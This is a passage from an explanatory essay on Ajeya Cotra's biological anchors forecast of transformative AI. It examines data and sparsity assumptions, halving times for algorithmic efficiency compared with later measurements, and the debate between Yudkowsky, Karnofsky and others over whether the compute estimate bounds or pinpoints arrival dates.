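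It is hard to tell how far $P$ should fall. One commenter on Cotra's 2022 update argued that a brain is probably larger than it would be if experience were plentiful. An animal can double its data only by living twice as long or taking in information twice as fast, so brains may have evolved extra computing capacity to make up for scarce experience. A network with plenty of data could then match a person while being much smaller than a brain. Another commenter objected that a larger network learns faster from anything new, and that this is the kind of intelligence that matters. The objection has some force because Cotra expected a transformative model to learn unfamiliar work about as quickly as a person does.

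The effect on the full forecast is smaller than the ninefold increase suggests. Nostalgebraist noted after checking the draft that Cotra's distribution for $\alpha$ already gave substantial probability to data needs that grow in proportion to size or faster.

### Sparse networks

The ratio of computation to parameters has a similar problem. In a simple network, each forward pass uses every parameter in roughly one multiplication and one addition. A mixture-of-experts network contains many sub-networks, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them, so its designers can add parameters without adding much computation per token. Cotra mentions one such network, GShard, which Google published in June 2020, as an exception to her ratio.

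If a sparse network uses one thirtieth of its parameters in each pass and $F$ stays at 1e16, it has about 9e15 parameters, where an ordinary network has 3e14. Under Cotra's data law, it then needs 15 times as many data points, so the estimated training computation also rises 15-fold, even though the design is meant to save computation. A forecaster can avoid this by counting only the parameters active in each pass, but then the sparse design doesn't change the estimate.

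If a sparse network can match an ordinary one with less computation per subjective second, a transformative model needs a lower $F$, so the saving should be counted there. Cotra based most of $F$ on the brain, which improvements in network design can't change. Only the factor of ten she added for the shortcomings of 2020 architectures could reflect the saving, and that factor is a judgement about architectures in general, with no separate allowance for sparsity.

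### The "efficient markets" cut

Because the distributions are so wide, some of their probability falls on training runs that companies could already afford in 2020. Cotra discounted these runs because, if one of them were enough, some company would probably have done it already. She called this an "efficient markets" argument.

The discount shrinks evenly with each order of magnitude between 1e23 FLOP, the size of AlphaStar's training run, and 1e27 FLOP, so a requirement of 1e25 FLOP keeps half its original probability. She then rescaled each distribution so it added up to one again. She also counted the lost probability against a hypothesis when she chose its weight, which is one reason the lifetime hypothesis got only 5%.

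The argument is sound for the very low values but weaker near the top of the discounted range. At Cotra's price of 1e17 FLOP per dollar, a run of 1e27 FLOP would have cost $10 billion in 2020, and a company could have declined to spend that much because it didn't know what it would get. Also, the absence of a transformative model in July 2020 is evidence about the methods companies already had, but Cotra's definition of the requirement also covers methods that researchers could have developed over the next 2–5 years. One of those might have needed only 1e25 FLOP, and no company could have used it yet.

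Companies have since trained models across most of the discounted range. Epoch AI estimated that training Google's 2022 language model PaLM took about 2.5e24 FLOP. It later estimated about 5e26 FLOP for Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, and newer models may have used more. Grok 4's total is 5,000 times AlphaStar's and half of 1e27, but it is a twentieth of the lifetime median and 1/20,000 of the short-horizon median.

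Nobody has yet made the economy grow ten times faster with a model of this size, so a forecaster who accepts Cotra's argument could now raise the cutoff. It could even go somewhat above 5e26, because a training run with 2025 methods achieves what would have taken a larger run with 2020 methods. But a training run tests only the method its developers chose, while the requirement is the least compute any method would need. A model's economic effects may also take years to appear.

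The cut applies only to the requirement with 2020 methods. Cotra expected better algorithms to lower the requirement in later years, possibly below 1e23 FLOP.

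## How do later efficiency gains enter the forecast?

Cotra assumed that better algorithms would halve the training requirement every two to three and a half years, until it reached a floor. Under hypothesis $i$, the requirement in year $t$ is

$$R_i(t) = R_i(2020) \times \max\left(2^{-(t-2020)/h_i},\ 10^{-m_i}\right)$$

Here $h_i$ is the halving time in years, and $m_i$ is the number of orders of magnitude by which the requirement can fall. Dividing $R_i(2020)$ by $R_i(t)$ gives the efficiency factor $A_Y$ in the main formula, so each hypothesis has its own $A_Y$. For example, with a halving time of two years and a maximum reduction of three orders of magnitude, the requirement falls 32-fold in ten years and 1,000-fold in twenty, and then stops falling.

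| Hypothesis | Halving time | Room for improvement | Median in 2020 (FLOP) | Median by 2100 (FLOP) | Floor reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 3.5 years | 2 orders of magnitude | 1e28 | 1e26 | 2043 |
| Short horizon | 3 years | 2 | 1e31 | 3e29 | 2040 |
| Genome | 3 years | 3 | 3e33 | 3e30 | 2050 |
| Medium horizon | 2 years | 3 | 3e34 | 3e31 | 2040 |
| Long horizon | 2 years | 4 | 1e38 | 1e34 | 2047 |
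| Evolution | 2 years | 5 | 1e41 | 1e36 | 2053 |

The dates in the last column are calculated from the formula, and the other figures are Cotra's, from Part 4. Her short-horizon figures are slightly inconsistent, because a hundredfold fall from 1e31 would give 1e29.

Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* quotes Cotra's reason for giving each hypothesis its own values. Cotra reasons that if a hypothesis has a low starting requirement, further progress should be harder and there should be less left to gain. This explains why the lifetime hypothesis has less room for gains than the evolution hypothesis, but not the particular numbers.

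The floors are quite restrictive. If the long-horizon hypothesis is right, all of the century's progress lowers the requirement to 1e34 FLOP, only slightly below where the medium-horizon hypothesis starts in 2020. Yet Cotra thought researchers might find ways to replace year-long data points with much shorter ones. Shortening them from a year to nine hours would cut the requirement about a thousandfold. That reduction would use three of the four orders of magnitude she allowed and, at her halving time, would take twenty years.

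### Where the halving times came from

Cotra explains her values for this input in a passage of Part 4 that *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* quotes at length. She says she had done "very little research into algorithmic progress trends" and had spent less time on this input than on any of the other three.

At the time, algorithms could easily seem less important than hardware and money. Epoch AI noted in 2022, as a reason a forecaster might focus on computation, that the computation used in training had grown ten-billion-fold since 2010, while algorithmic efficiency had grown 44-fold since 2012.

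The figure of 44 comes from Cotra's main source, *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, a 2020 paper by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI. They trained six open-source networks dating from 2012 to 2019, each among the best of its time at recognising objects in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They recorded the FLOP each network needed to match the 2012 performance of AlexNet, the earliest of the six. EfficientNet-B0, from 2019, needed about 44 times fewer FLOP than AlexNet. A curve fitted to all six results showed the required FLOP halving about every 16 months.

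This measurement suits the formula because it holds capability fixed and tracks how much less computation is needed to reach it. But it rests on only six data points from one task, and by 2019 the best networks were far better than AlexNet. Hernandez and Brown also found faster improvement in some reinforcement learning systems and some transformers, the type of network behind GPT-3. For comparison, they cited commercial software for mixed integer programs, which are optimisation problems where some quantities must be whole numbers. On fixed hardware, the time this software needed to solve a standard set of these problems halved every 13 months between 1996 and 2017.

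Cotra's other source was Katja Grace's *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (2013). Cotra didn't examine it in detail, because Grace wrote it largely before the deep learning boom, most of it concerns other kinds of software, and its results are hard to convert into halving times. Cotra relied instead on Paul Christiano, who knew the results and thought they implied halving times of 13 to 36 months.

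She then made the halving times longer for two reasons. Large groups of researchers can work directly on a well-defined benchmark such as ImageNet, but nobody can directly reduce the computation needed to train a transformative model, because nobody has trained one. Progress has to come indirectly, for instance when an improvement to language models happens to help. A transformative model might also need progress on several partly separate problems, such as vision, language and motor control. If each took a third of the computation, halving the amount used for language alone would reduce the total by only a sixth.

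These considerations are reasonable, but they don't determine how large the adjustment should be. Cotra wrote that there was "massive room for judgment" and that some readers would want to adjust in the other direction. Her final halving times are 1.5 to 2.6 times as long as Hernandez and Brown's 16 months.

There was a good reason to adjust the estimate toward faster progress instead. According to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, later research found that the apparent speed of algorithmic progress varies by a factor of ten with the difficulty of the task. Hard tasks leave more room for progress because researchers have already made most of the available improvements on easy ones. Matching AlexNet was easy by 2019, so progress on it was probably slower than progress at the frontier.

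### Incremental progress and breakthroughs

Cotra distinguished two kinds of progress. Only the first, the steady refinement of architectures and learning algorithms, has a halving time. The second, breakthroughs that make practically impossible training feasible, enters the calculation only through the shrinking 10% of probability beyond the evolution hypothesis.

The formula can't represent a large, sudden saving under one of the six hypotheses. Suppose the long-horizon hypothesis is right, and in 2030 somebody finds a method that needs only 1e31 FLOP. In the formula, the requirement falls gradually and can't go below 1e34 FLOP. The discovery can't shift probability to the short-horizon hypothesis either, because the hypotheses' relative weights are fixed.

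Cotra allowed for the discovery of new methods when she interpreted the results. Epoch AI reports that she thought the model understated the probability of transformative AI in later years, because by then researchers would probably have found routes other than scaling up the methods of 2020. She thought it overstated the probability in the early years, when unforeseen obstacles such as regulation might get in the way.

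Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made a more basic objection. He expected a new paradigm to make the calculation irrelevant, and doubted that anyone could express such a change as a rate of algorithmic progress. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* compares this to aeroplanes, which people could build in 1920 but not in 1900. If no amount of money would have let engineers build one in 1900, it makes no sense to ask how many times cheaper aeroplanes had become by 1920. Similarly, if the methods of 2020 could never produce a transformative model, $R_i(2020)$ is infinite and remains infinite even if halved.

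According to the retrospective, no such change had happened by 2026, and improvements since 2020 have been measurable as multiples of computation. That's fair for the capabilities people have measured so far, but it may not hold for a transformative model, which is the only capability level in Cotra's formula.

### How fast have algorithms improved?

Almost all later estimates of steady progress are faster than Cotra's. In a tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute from June to October 2022, 169 participants forecast how much training efficiency on ImageNet would improve over AlexNet by 2024 and by 2030. From the median answers of about 30 superforecasters, Hadshar calculated an expected halving time of 1.6 years, which is shorter than any of Cotra's values but longer than the 16 months Hernandez and Brown had already measured. The forecasters gave several reasons to expect a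 slowdown, including developers' focus on bigger models and a possible hard limit on how little compute is needed to train a good image classifier.

In December 2022 Epoch AI published an estimate of about nine months, reached by fitting a statistical model based on scaling laws. Dorner's 2021 study of deep reinforcement learning found that the efficiency with which systems learn from experience doubled every 5 to 18 months. This is a slightly different quantity, since a system can learn from less experience but use more computation on each piece of it.

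*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, revised in February 2026, collects three estimates for language models:

- Epoch AI found that the training computation needed to reach a set level of performance had halved about every eight months.
- Gundlach and colleagues estimated in 2025 that efficiency was improving about threefold a year. They tracked the falling price of a given level of performance, considered only open models so that price cuts due to competition wouldn't count, and divided out the falling cost of hardware.
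- Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed in 2025 that the rate was about fourfold a year. Cotra names him as one of two technical advisers whose discussions with her led to the 2020 report.

If efficiency improves by a factor of $g$ each year, the halving time in months is $12 \ln 2 / \ln g$. For a threefold improvement, this gives about 7.6 months.

| Estimate | Improvement per year | Halving time |
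|---|---|---|
| Cotra, lifetime hypothesis | 1.2x | 42 months |
| Cotra, short horizon and genome | 1.3x | 36 months |
| Cotra, medium horizon, long horizon and evolution | 1.4x | 24 months |
| Superforecasters, for ImageNet | 1.5x | 19 months |
| Hernandez and Brown, for ImageNet | 1.7x | 16 months |
| Epoch AI, 2022 | 2.5x | 9 months |
| Epoch AI, for language models | 2.8x | 8 months |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 3x | 7.6 months |
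| Amodei | 4x | 6 months |

The last three estimates agree closely, but they aren't equally good evidence. Amodei's figure is a guess, though he is well placed to make one. Gundlach and colleagues worked from prices, so they didn't measure training computation directly. Epoch AI measured the quantity Cotra's formula uses, but for models scored on how well they predict the next word in standard collections of text.

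Some forecasters have suggested higher rates of efficiency gain, from about 4.5x to 6.3x a year. The highest figure allows for improvements that save more computation in larger training runs, such as replacing older language networks with transformers. Measurements on small models miss part of that saving. The forecaster who made this adjustment was very unsure how big it should be.

If the requirement fell by a factor of three each year, it would fall a hundredfold in 4.2 years. Counting from July 2020, the short-horizon and lifetime hypotheses, which allow a hundredfold improvement, would have reached their floors in September 2024. The medium-horizon and genome hypotheses, which allow a thousandfold improvement, would reach theirs after about 6.3 years, towards the end of 2026. Under Cotra's own halving times, these hypotheses would reach their floors between 2040 and 2050.

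If the compute requirement for a transformative model has fallen as fast as the requirements for the language benchmarks, Cotra's floors for the hypotheses that require less compute were too high. But language benchmarks are another proxy. The requirement for a transformative model may have fallen more slowly, as she expected, though nobody can check this without a transformative model to train.

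### What a faster rate does to the dates

Changing the halving time alone makes surprisingly little difference to the later dates. Suppose the price of computation falls as Cotra projected, and spending grows as she projected from $1 billion in 2025, the figure Hadshar gives for her forecast of that year's most expensive training run. If American GDP grows at 3% a year, the median requirements become affordable in roughly these years:

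| Hypothesis | Cotra's halving time, with her floor | 3x a year, with her floor | 3x a year, no floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short horizon | 2035 | 2034 | 2028 |
| Medium horizon | 2044 | 2044 | 2032 |
| Long horizon | 2063 | 2063 | 2037 |

For the medium and long horizons, even Cotra's slow progress reaches the floor before anyone can afford the training run. Faster progress only gets there sooner, and then the project still has to wait for cheaper computers and bigger budgets. The date moves only when the floor is removed or lowered. (The calculation assumes that progress continues at full speed until it stops. If it slowed down gradually as it approached the floor, a faster rate would help somewhat more.)

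This may be why the superforecasters' view of algorithms had so little effect when Hadshar put it into Cotra's model. Their forecasts as a whole moved the median date from about 2050 to about 2090, almost entirely because they expected computers to get cheaper more slowly and spending to grow more slowly. The results barely changed when, as a check, Hadshar lengthened their halving time for algorithmic progress from 1.6 to 2.72 years, copying Cotra's adjustment for the difference between ImageNet and a transformative task.

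A forecaster who accepts the measured rates must also decide how to treat the floors. Cotra based the halving times on data, though it was thin, but she supported the floors only with the general argument that a low requirement leaves less room for improvement.

### Explaining the late dates

In 2023 Tom Davidson, a colleague of Cotra's at Open Philanthropy, published a version of the model in which AI speeds up AI research, which moved the median forecast from 2053 to 2043. Two years later John Crox compared Davidson's assumptions with Epoch AI's data for 2020 to 2025 and its projections for the next few years. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* bases its diagnosis on Crox's results.

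Crox compared growth in "effective compute", which is physical computation multiplied by the efficiency gained from better algorithms. It grew 10.7x a year by Epoch AI's figures, with 3.6x from more computation and 3.0x from better algorithms. According to the retrospective, Cotra and Davidson had expected 3.6x in total, with algorithms improving by about 30% a year. They were fairly close on spending and the price of computation, but left out the increasing length of training runs. When Crox put Epoch AI's numbers into Davidson's model, the median date for human-level AI moved to 2030.

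The expected total of 3.6x is doubtful. The retrospective gives the same number for the actual growth in physical computation, and Cotra's own assumptions for the years after 2025 imply a total of only about 2.4x. Spending that doubles every two years grows 1.4x a year. A price of computation that halves every two and a half years multiplies this by 1.3, and better algorithms multiply it by another 1.3.

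By that estimate, physical computation has grown almost twice as fast each year as Cotra assumed it would after 2025, and algorithms have improved 2.3 times as fast. Algorithms account for slightly more than half of the gap. The comparison isn't entirely fair to Cotra, because she expected spending to rise much faster before 2025 than after.

According to the retrospective, correcting algorithmic progress alone would have brought the forecast "very close", but that depends on the floors. Crox recalculated Davidson's model, but in Cotra's own formula a faster halving time leaves the medium-horizon median at 2044. To get a median near 2030 from her model, a forecaster would also have to lower the floors or change something else.

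The corrected date also gains little support from matching what many people now expect. Daniel Kokotajlo has recalled changing each parameter in Cotra's spreadsheet to the value he thought right and getting a median of around 2030. Yudkowsky objected that if the same method can produce 2030 or 2050, people may be choosing the inputs to suit a date they already have in mind. Kokotajlo replied that working with the model had changed his intuitions, though he accepted that people tend to fit models to their intuitions. Crox's recalculation is less open to this objection, because he took his inputs from data that Epoch AI had collected for other purposes.

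Cotra's use of single values for prices, spending and algorithmic progress made the error worse. The main objection in *A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines* was that the final forecast left out her uncertainty about these inputs, although she called them "much more tentative and unstable" than her distributions for the six hypotheses.

Suppose a forecaster thinks the halving time is equally likely to be one year or four. By 2030 the requirement would fall about 1,000-fold in the fast case and sixfold in the slow one. Using a single middle value of two years gives a 32-fold fall and leaves out the 50% chance of a 1,000-fold fall. A commenter on the post similarly argued that added uncertainty should raise the probability of transformative AI by 2030, because it makes both extremes of the distribution more likely.

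The post drew the opposite conclusion about dates. It also objected that Cotra expected computers to get cheaper too quickly, and suggested similar caution about anything that depends on hardware, possibly including algorithms. Epoch AI's later figures pointed to faster progress instead. But the post's structural criticism was right, and a distribution for the halving time would have given some weight to the rates researchers later measured. Cotra did test how sensitive her results were to the inputs, but *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* says she still gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as those in the middle of the range now discussed.

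In August 2022, Cotra revised her median from 2050 to 2040. The changes to inputs that Hadshar records concern hardware and spending. Cotra had based her price on the V100, a graphics processor that Nvidia had already replaced with one two to three times as powerful. She had also used rental prices, although big companies pay two to three times less, and had assumed that training runs use a third of a processor's capacity, although they had since reached about half. Correcting these assumptions raised her estimate for 2025 to 3.8e18 FLOP per dollar, roughly ten times what her original assumptions imply. However, she thought a billion-dollar training run by 2025 had become a little less likely after a fall in technology shares. Hadshar, writing after the revision, still gives her halving times as 2 to 3.5 years.

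### A faster rate makes the definition matter more

Cotra's definition of 2020 methods allows for 2–5 years of further work. At her halving times, the interpretation of that allowance hardly mattered. With a two-year halving time, five years of progress cuts the compute required by a factor of about 6, which is small next to a distribution that covers 22 orders of magnitude.

If efficiency improves 3x a year, five years of progress makes training 243 times more efficient. Suppose one forecaster counts everything discovered before July 2025 as part of the 2020 requirement, and another counts it as later progress. If they use the same value of $R$, their estimates of what a 2025 training run could achieve will differ by more than two orders of magnitude. A third forecaster who counts the improvements in both places will get a 2025 requirement that is 243 times too low.

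A forecaster who assumes the faster rate of 3x a year also can't rely on the width of Cotra's distribution for model size to absorb an error about what counted as available in 2020. She meant the width to absorb ten years of progress, which is a factor of between 7 and 32 with her halving times. At 3x a year, ten years of progress is a factor of about 59,000, more than the gap between her medians for the short and medium horizons.

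The measured rates don't help with this, because they come from comparing how much computation models from different years needed to reach the same score. This comparison leaves out what researchers could have built in 2020 with a few more years of work, so an improvement that belongs in $R$ appears in the data as later progress.

When an improvement saves more computation at larger scales, the efficiency factor depends on the size of the training run as well as the year. A single halving time doesn't account for this, because it applies the same factor for a year's progress at every scale. The short-horizon median is about 20,000 times the computation Epoch AI estimated for Grok 4, and nobody has compared old and new methods at anything like that size. The gain there might be much more than threefold a year, or some of the new methods might stop helping.

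## Did the report claim that future AI would be built this way?

Cotra did not claim that anyone would build transformative AI by training an enlarged network of 2020. She wrote in Part 4 that once a project can afford to do it that way, somebody will plausibly have done it "through that route or any cheaper route". According to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, she even thought that many interacting technologies might be a likelier cause of the transition than one giant training run. But when she and her colleagues thought concretely about strategy, they often pictured a single deep learning model or a cluster of similar ones, as she told Filan. (Deep learning means training neural networks with many layers.)

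If developers build transformative AI with a different method from the one Ajeya Cotra described, her estimate of the computation required may not help much in predicting when it will arrive. Eliezer Yudkowsky made this objection at length in 2021, and several people replied.

### Yudkowsky's objection

Yudkowsky, in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, set out his case as a dialogue with an imaginary spokesperson for Open Philanthropy. He wrote both sides, so the spokesperson's answers are only his guesses at what a defender of the forecast would say. His argument has four steps:

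1. The date depends on how much computing power people have, how much they know about building AI, and how much computing power they need at each level of knowledge. Only the first has a graph that anyone can extend.
2. Knowledge accumulates, and developers look for the cheapest method they can find. By 2050 they will have had thirty years to find something better than the methods of 2020.
3. The new method will probably use computation in a different way. Cotra's quantities, such as the number of parameters, may not even apply to it if an important part of the system isn't a neural network.
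4. The computation that a 2020 method would need is therefore a poor guide to what the new method will need, and without that second number nobody can calculate the date.

For the second step, he pointed to past progress in methods. He suggested that in 1960, the least computationally demanding way to get human-level AI out of an unlimited computer might have been to rerun evolution, which he estimated would take 1e43 operations. Gradient descent had since reduced the computation needed by about ten orders of magnitude. People in 1960 could have expected a more efficient method to appear, even though they couldn't have known it would be gradient descent.

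He supported the third step with the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict how people would rate films. The winning entry in 2007 averaged the predictions of 107 models, because there was then no standard way to improve a single model by giving it far more computation. A forecaster who extrapolated from those methods would not have thought of giant training runs.

Yudkowsky also compared computation with energy. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that AI will arrive when computers can draw 20 watts. He thought people reject that forecast because they know how differently brains and chips use energy, and that they would reject the forecast from computation too if they knew as much about how brains and chips use computation. The comparison is not quite fair to Cotra, because she had measurements of how neural networks improve with more computation, and nobody has similar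 measurements for watts. But her measurements concern the networks of her time, so they can't be used to answer the third step.

He allowed that deep learning might last. If transformative AI came in 2025, he wrote, developers might well build it with a method that some researchers already knew, in which case Cotra's estimate must have been wrong for another reason. If it came in 2040, they would use a method she couldn't describe. This is a good argument against treating 2050 as a best guess, but a weaker one against the 2020 requirement, which can be correct even if nobody ever carries out the training run.

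### The test by hindsight

Cotra's formula includes a halving time for better algorithms, and Yudkowsky tested whether this can account for a method that needs less computation. He argued that if the computation needed for a task halves every two to three years, older methods with more computation should be able to match newer ones. Researchers should have been able to reach the level of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, with pre-transformer networks and only about twice the computation. They should also have been able to play Go at a professional level with 2006 methods and 8 to 16 times the computation of AlphaGo, DeepMind's 2016 program. By 2021, about fifty times the computation should have been enough to reproduce any deep learning result with methods from before deep learning, which he plainly thought absurd.

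His figure of fifty is a fair reading of Cotra's assumptions, since her halving times of 2 to 3.5 years give a factor of between about 20 and 180 over the fifteen years from 2006 to 2021.

However, the test forbids any technique invented after the starting year, so it applies to the narrowest reading of "2020 architectures and algorithms", in which the methods stay fixed. Cotra replied in the comments that her definition gives 2–5 years to a team about the size of AlphaGo's, whatever the starting year. The team can buy as much computation, data and low-skilled labour as it needs at that year's prices, even if it costs ten quadrillion dollars.

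This reply settles two points that Part 3 leaves open. One team does the work, rather than the whole field, and each year's requirement comes with its own 2–5 years of further work, so that period moves forward with time.

It also changes the result of the test. A team starting in 2017 might have invented the transformer, since researchers at Google published it that year, so the GPT-2 example shows very little. The Go example is harder to judge. A team starting in 2006 would have had to finish by 2011, a year before AlexNet convinced most of the field that deep networks worked. The team might have discovered this early, since it would have had so much computation for experiments. Cotra thought a good team could have matched AlphaGo several years earlier with significantly more computation, but she wasn't sure how much more. Nobody has run such an experiment, so her answer is a judgement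 about what a team would have discovered.

Another commenter suggested that the halving time is an average and that progress on some tasks will have been much faster, which would explain why the test fails in individual cases. But a forecast of transformative AI depends on the rate for one particular capability, and nobody knows whether that rate is close to the average.

### What an upper bound requires

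Holden Karnofsky replied in December 2021 that Yudkowsky mostly criticized assumptions the report explicitly does not make. In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Karnofsky agreed that the forecast "acts as if" developers will use brute-force trial and error on very long tasks, but he thought they almost certainly won't. He expected useful narrow systems to attract money and produce data, and developers to make them gradually broader. He expected some combination of systems to eventually automate enough research to be transformative, without any single "master run".

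He found the forecast useful anyway, as a way of bounding the date. A climate model tries to include every major factor that affects temperature. Cotra's model leaves out factors that will almost certainly matter, so he didn't use it to pick out the likeliest year. He used it to judge by what year the absence of transformative AI would be surprising. The reasoning can be written as an inequality:

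$$P(\text{TAI by } Y) \ge P(\text{somebody could succeed by the scaled-up route by } Y)$$

If developers find a cheaper route first, transformative AI arrives sooner, so the chance of having it by a given year is still at least the chance that the scaled-up route succeeds by then. Suppose the scaled-up route has a 50% chance of succeeding by 2050, and an unforeseen method has an independent 20% chance. The chance that at least one succeeds is 60%. The forecaster doesn't need to know anything about the unforeseen method to be sure that this chance is at least 50%.

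But the right-hand side depends on more than the price of computation. The training run also has to work, the data and training environments have to be ready, and somebody has to be willing and allowed to do it. If the forecaster in the example halves her estimate of the chance that the run would work, the 50% becomes 25% and the total falls to 40%. If the run would never work, the inequality is still true but uninformative, because its right-hand side is zero.

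Yudkowsky disputed the bound because he suspected that the exact GPT architecture, scaled up to the size of a brain and trained by the methods of the day, would stop improving not very far beyond GPT-3. Karnofsky didn't expect the exact architecture to work either, but he thought something not too far from it was a strong contender, given decades to develop new techniques and environments.

Karnofsky's answer is reasonable, but it defends a looser claim than Cotra's definition. It relies on decades of innovation, much more than the 2–5 years of work in the definition. His bound therefore applies to methods descended from those of 2020, and the 2020 requirement might still be infinite. Later models have gone well beyond GPT-3, and *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* says that most of the assumptions Cotra's contemporaries challenged have held up. But developers have also changed how they train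 their models, so this doesn't test Yudkowsky's guess about the exact architecture.

Yudkowsky had his imaginary spokesperson point out that the doubt about whether the run would work also caused a problem for his own argument. If the scaled-up route would work, Cotra's dates are an upper bound, and Yudkowsky can reasonably say that better methods will bring AI sooner. If it wouldn't work, the dates are not an upper bound, and he can't use the argument about better methods to conclude that they are too late. Yudkowsky admitted that there was "some justice to that". He restated his position as two separate claims: that the biological estimate provides very little information about the date, and that his own view of AI, which doesn't depend on the estimate, leads him to expect it sooner.

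### How much the bound says about dates

Karnofsky turned his sense of what would be surprising into probabilities, and gave the range of other answers he could sympathise with.

| Transformative AI by | His probability | Range he could sympathise with |
|---|---|---|
| 2036 | At least 10% | 10% to 50% |
| 2060 | 50% | 25% to 75% |
| 2100 | About two thirds | One third to 90% |

Karnofsky's probabilities for 2060 and 2100 treat Cotra's projection as a rough bound on how long transformative AI might take. In that projection, a project could afford almost the largest training run anyone could imagine needing by 2060, and researchers would have had forty years to solve the other problems. Karnofsky would be at least "mildly surprised" if transformative AI hadn't arrived by then. That would normally mean a probability of 60–65% for him, but he lowered it to 50% because he thought such a large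 claim carries a burden of proof.

An upper bound on the date can show that transformative AI is likely by some year, but not that it is unlikely before then, because a method that needs less compute might arrive at any time. The upper limit of 50% for 2036 therefore needs a different argument. Karnofsky thought fifteen years might be too short to assemble the right data and environments, and he saw no particular reason to expect a completely different paradigm in that time. Those are judgements about how quickly knowledge will grow, which Yudkowsky said nobody could graph.

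Cotra treated the number as a rough central estimate, not just a bound, although she knew it left out both other routes and other obstacles. Karnofsky's reply therefore answers the charge that she assumed methods would stay the same, but it doesn't justify 2050 as a median. That would require the omitted routes and obstacles to roughly cancel out, and neither Cotra nor Karnofsky offered a calculation to show that they do.

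### Converting later computation into 2020 computation

In the comments on Yudkowsky's essay, the alignment researcher Mark Xu defended the estimate even for the case where 2020 methods stop improving. He treated computation in different years rather like money in different years. In his account, transformative AI needs some amount of 2020-equivalent computation, and each FLOP in a later year is equivalent to $N$ FLOP in 2020. If $N$ grows smoothly, a forecaster can project it without knowing which algorithms will produce the growth.

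Xu thought that every algorithm improves with more computation up to a point, after which the returns fall steeply. In his view, old and new algorithms perform similarly at small scales, and the main advantage of a new one is that it keeps improving for longer as computation grows. When an algorithm reaches its limit, researchers move on to the next, and overall performance keeps rising with computation much as before. He was not sure that his examples were right, and said this was only part of his view.

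Carl Shulman made the related argument that computation deserved the most attention in a forecast because it had historically grown by many orders of magnitude, while the human effort devoted to AI had grown by only a few. He thought the forecast should also include effort and time.

The AI researcher Vanessa Kosoy asked what it meant to convert a later algorithm's computation into a 2020 equivalent. If 2020 algorithms stop improving with more computation before they match the later algorithm, no realistic amount of 2020 computation is equivalent. The alternative is to extend the 2020 performance curve as if it had never flattened, but she saw no reason why one smooth relation should hold across very different algorithms. Even if it did, a forecaster would have to know how far along the curve transformative AI lies. That would require a measure of real-world ability, something like a chess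 rating, and nobody has one.

The difficulty is easier to see if the exchange rate is written as a function of the performance level $p$:

$$N(p) = \frac{C_{\text{old}}(p)}{C_{\text{new}}(p)}$$

Here $C_{\text{old}}(p)$ and $C_{\text{new}}(p)$ are the computation that the old and new methods need to reach level $p$. A single rate for each year requires $N(p)$ to be about the same at every level that matters. If the old method can never reach $p$, $N(p)$ is infinite.

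Chess provides some direct evidence. One commenter compared Fritz, which won the 1995 world computer chess championship, with a modern version of Stockfish. Modern software would have won that championship with about 50 times less computation than Fritz used, and modern hardware would have cut the cost of the computation by far more than a factor of 1,000. Measured at the 1995 level of play, then, software had improved at a fairly modest rate. But the commenter added that old algorithms basically can't reach the 2015 level, however much computation they have.

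This supports Kosoy's doubt and suggests that Yudkowsky was right to choose recent achievements for his test. It isn't decisive against Cotra's definition, because that definition gives a team several years to improve a program, while the 1995 program was fixed. It is also compatible with Xu's picture, in which a new algorithm mainly contributes a longer range. But on that picture the 2020 requirement is only a unit of account, a point on an imaginary curve that no 2020 method has to follow.

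Cotra meant it as more than that. Her calculation for a brain-sized network also starts from how actual networks behave, as Kosoy pointed out, and doesn't show where transformative AI would fall on an extended curve. Xu himself said the main problem was the original estimate of the requirement. Daniel Kokotajlo replied to Kosoy that 1e35 FLOP would probably be enough with 2020 methods. If he is right, the equivalence has a literal meaning for transformative AI. But his claim is a guess about whether the methods would work, and the smoothness of later progress isn't evidence for it.

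### A brain-like algorithm

Steven Byrnes, who researches the safety of brain-like AI, described in 2021 how a new method could make most of Cotra's estimates irrelevant. He assumed that human intelligence depends on a learning algorithm fundamentally different from deep learning, that people could understand it, and that somebody would eventually work it out. He didn't argue for these assumptions, and he acknowledged that Cotra had rejected them.

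If they hold, the natural starting point is 1e24 FLOP, the lifetime hypothesis's estimate before Cotra's thousandfold adjustment. That much compute would cost about $10 million at her 2020 price. Byrnes saw no reason to apply the adjustment to an algorithm that learns the way the brain does.

He thought the true figure might even be well below 1e24. Suppose a ring of 30 neurons produces a repeating signal. Simulating every neuron and connection takes a lot of arithmetic, but a programmer who understands what the ring does can replace it with a single sine function.

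Byrnes also rejected Cotra's "efficient markets" cut for his scenario, since no company could have used an algorithm that nobody had discovered.

He thought it plausible, meaning more than 25% likely, that companies could train such systems to a transformative level on an industrial scale within ten years of the discovery. Deep learning took about seven years to get from AlexNet to GPT-2, and much of its infrastructure would carry over to the new algorithm. The training itself might not take long. AlphaStar's 1e23 FLOP run took 14 days, so a 1e24 FLOP run would take 140 days at the same speed, if the new algorithm could run in parallel to the same extent.

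In this scenario the price of computation has almost no effect on the date. The computation was already affordable in 2020, and the date depends on when someone finds the missing idea. Cotra's formula can't represent this. Even the floor for her lifetime hypothesis is a hundred times Byrnes's starting point.

Byrnes gives a concrete example of what Yudkowsky had in mind, though without arguing for the assumptions behind it. The example doesn't refute Karnofsky's bound, because Byrnes agreed that the time needed by one route is only an upper limit on the time needed overall. It does show how far below that limit the actual time could be.

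### Changing the inputs

Kokotajlo defended the framework but didn't think it needed Cotra's six hypotheses. He agreed that it would be misleading to make everyone spread all their probability over them. When he used the model, he replaced them with his own probabilities for how many orders of magnitude of computation would be needed. A forecaster who expects a new paradigm could add a probability for that, and one who worries about data could add a limit on data. He thought Yudkowsky's objection called for adjustments like these rather than a different model. He also pointed out that people need some distribution over dates to decide whether to go to graduate school or which research to take on.

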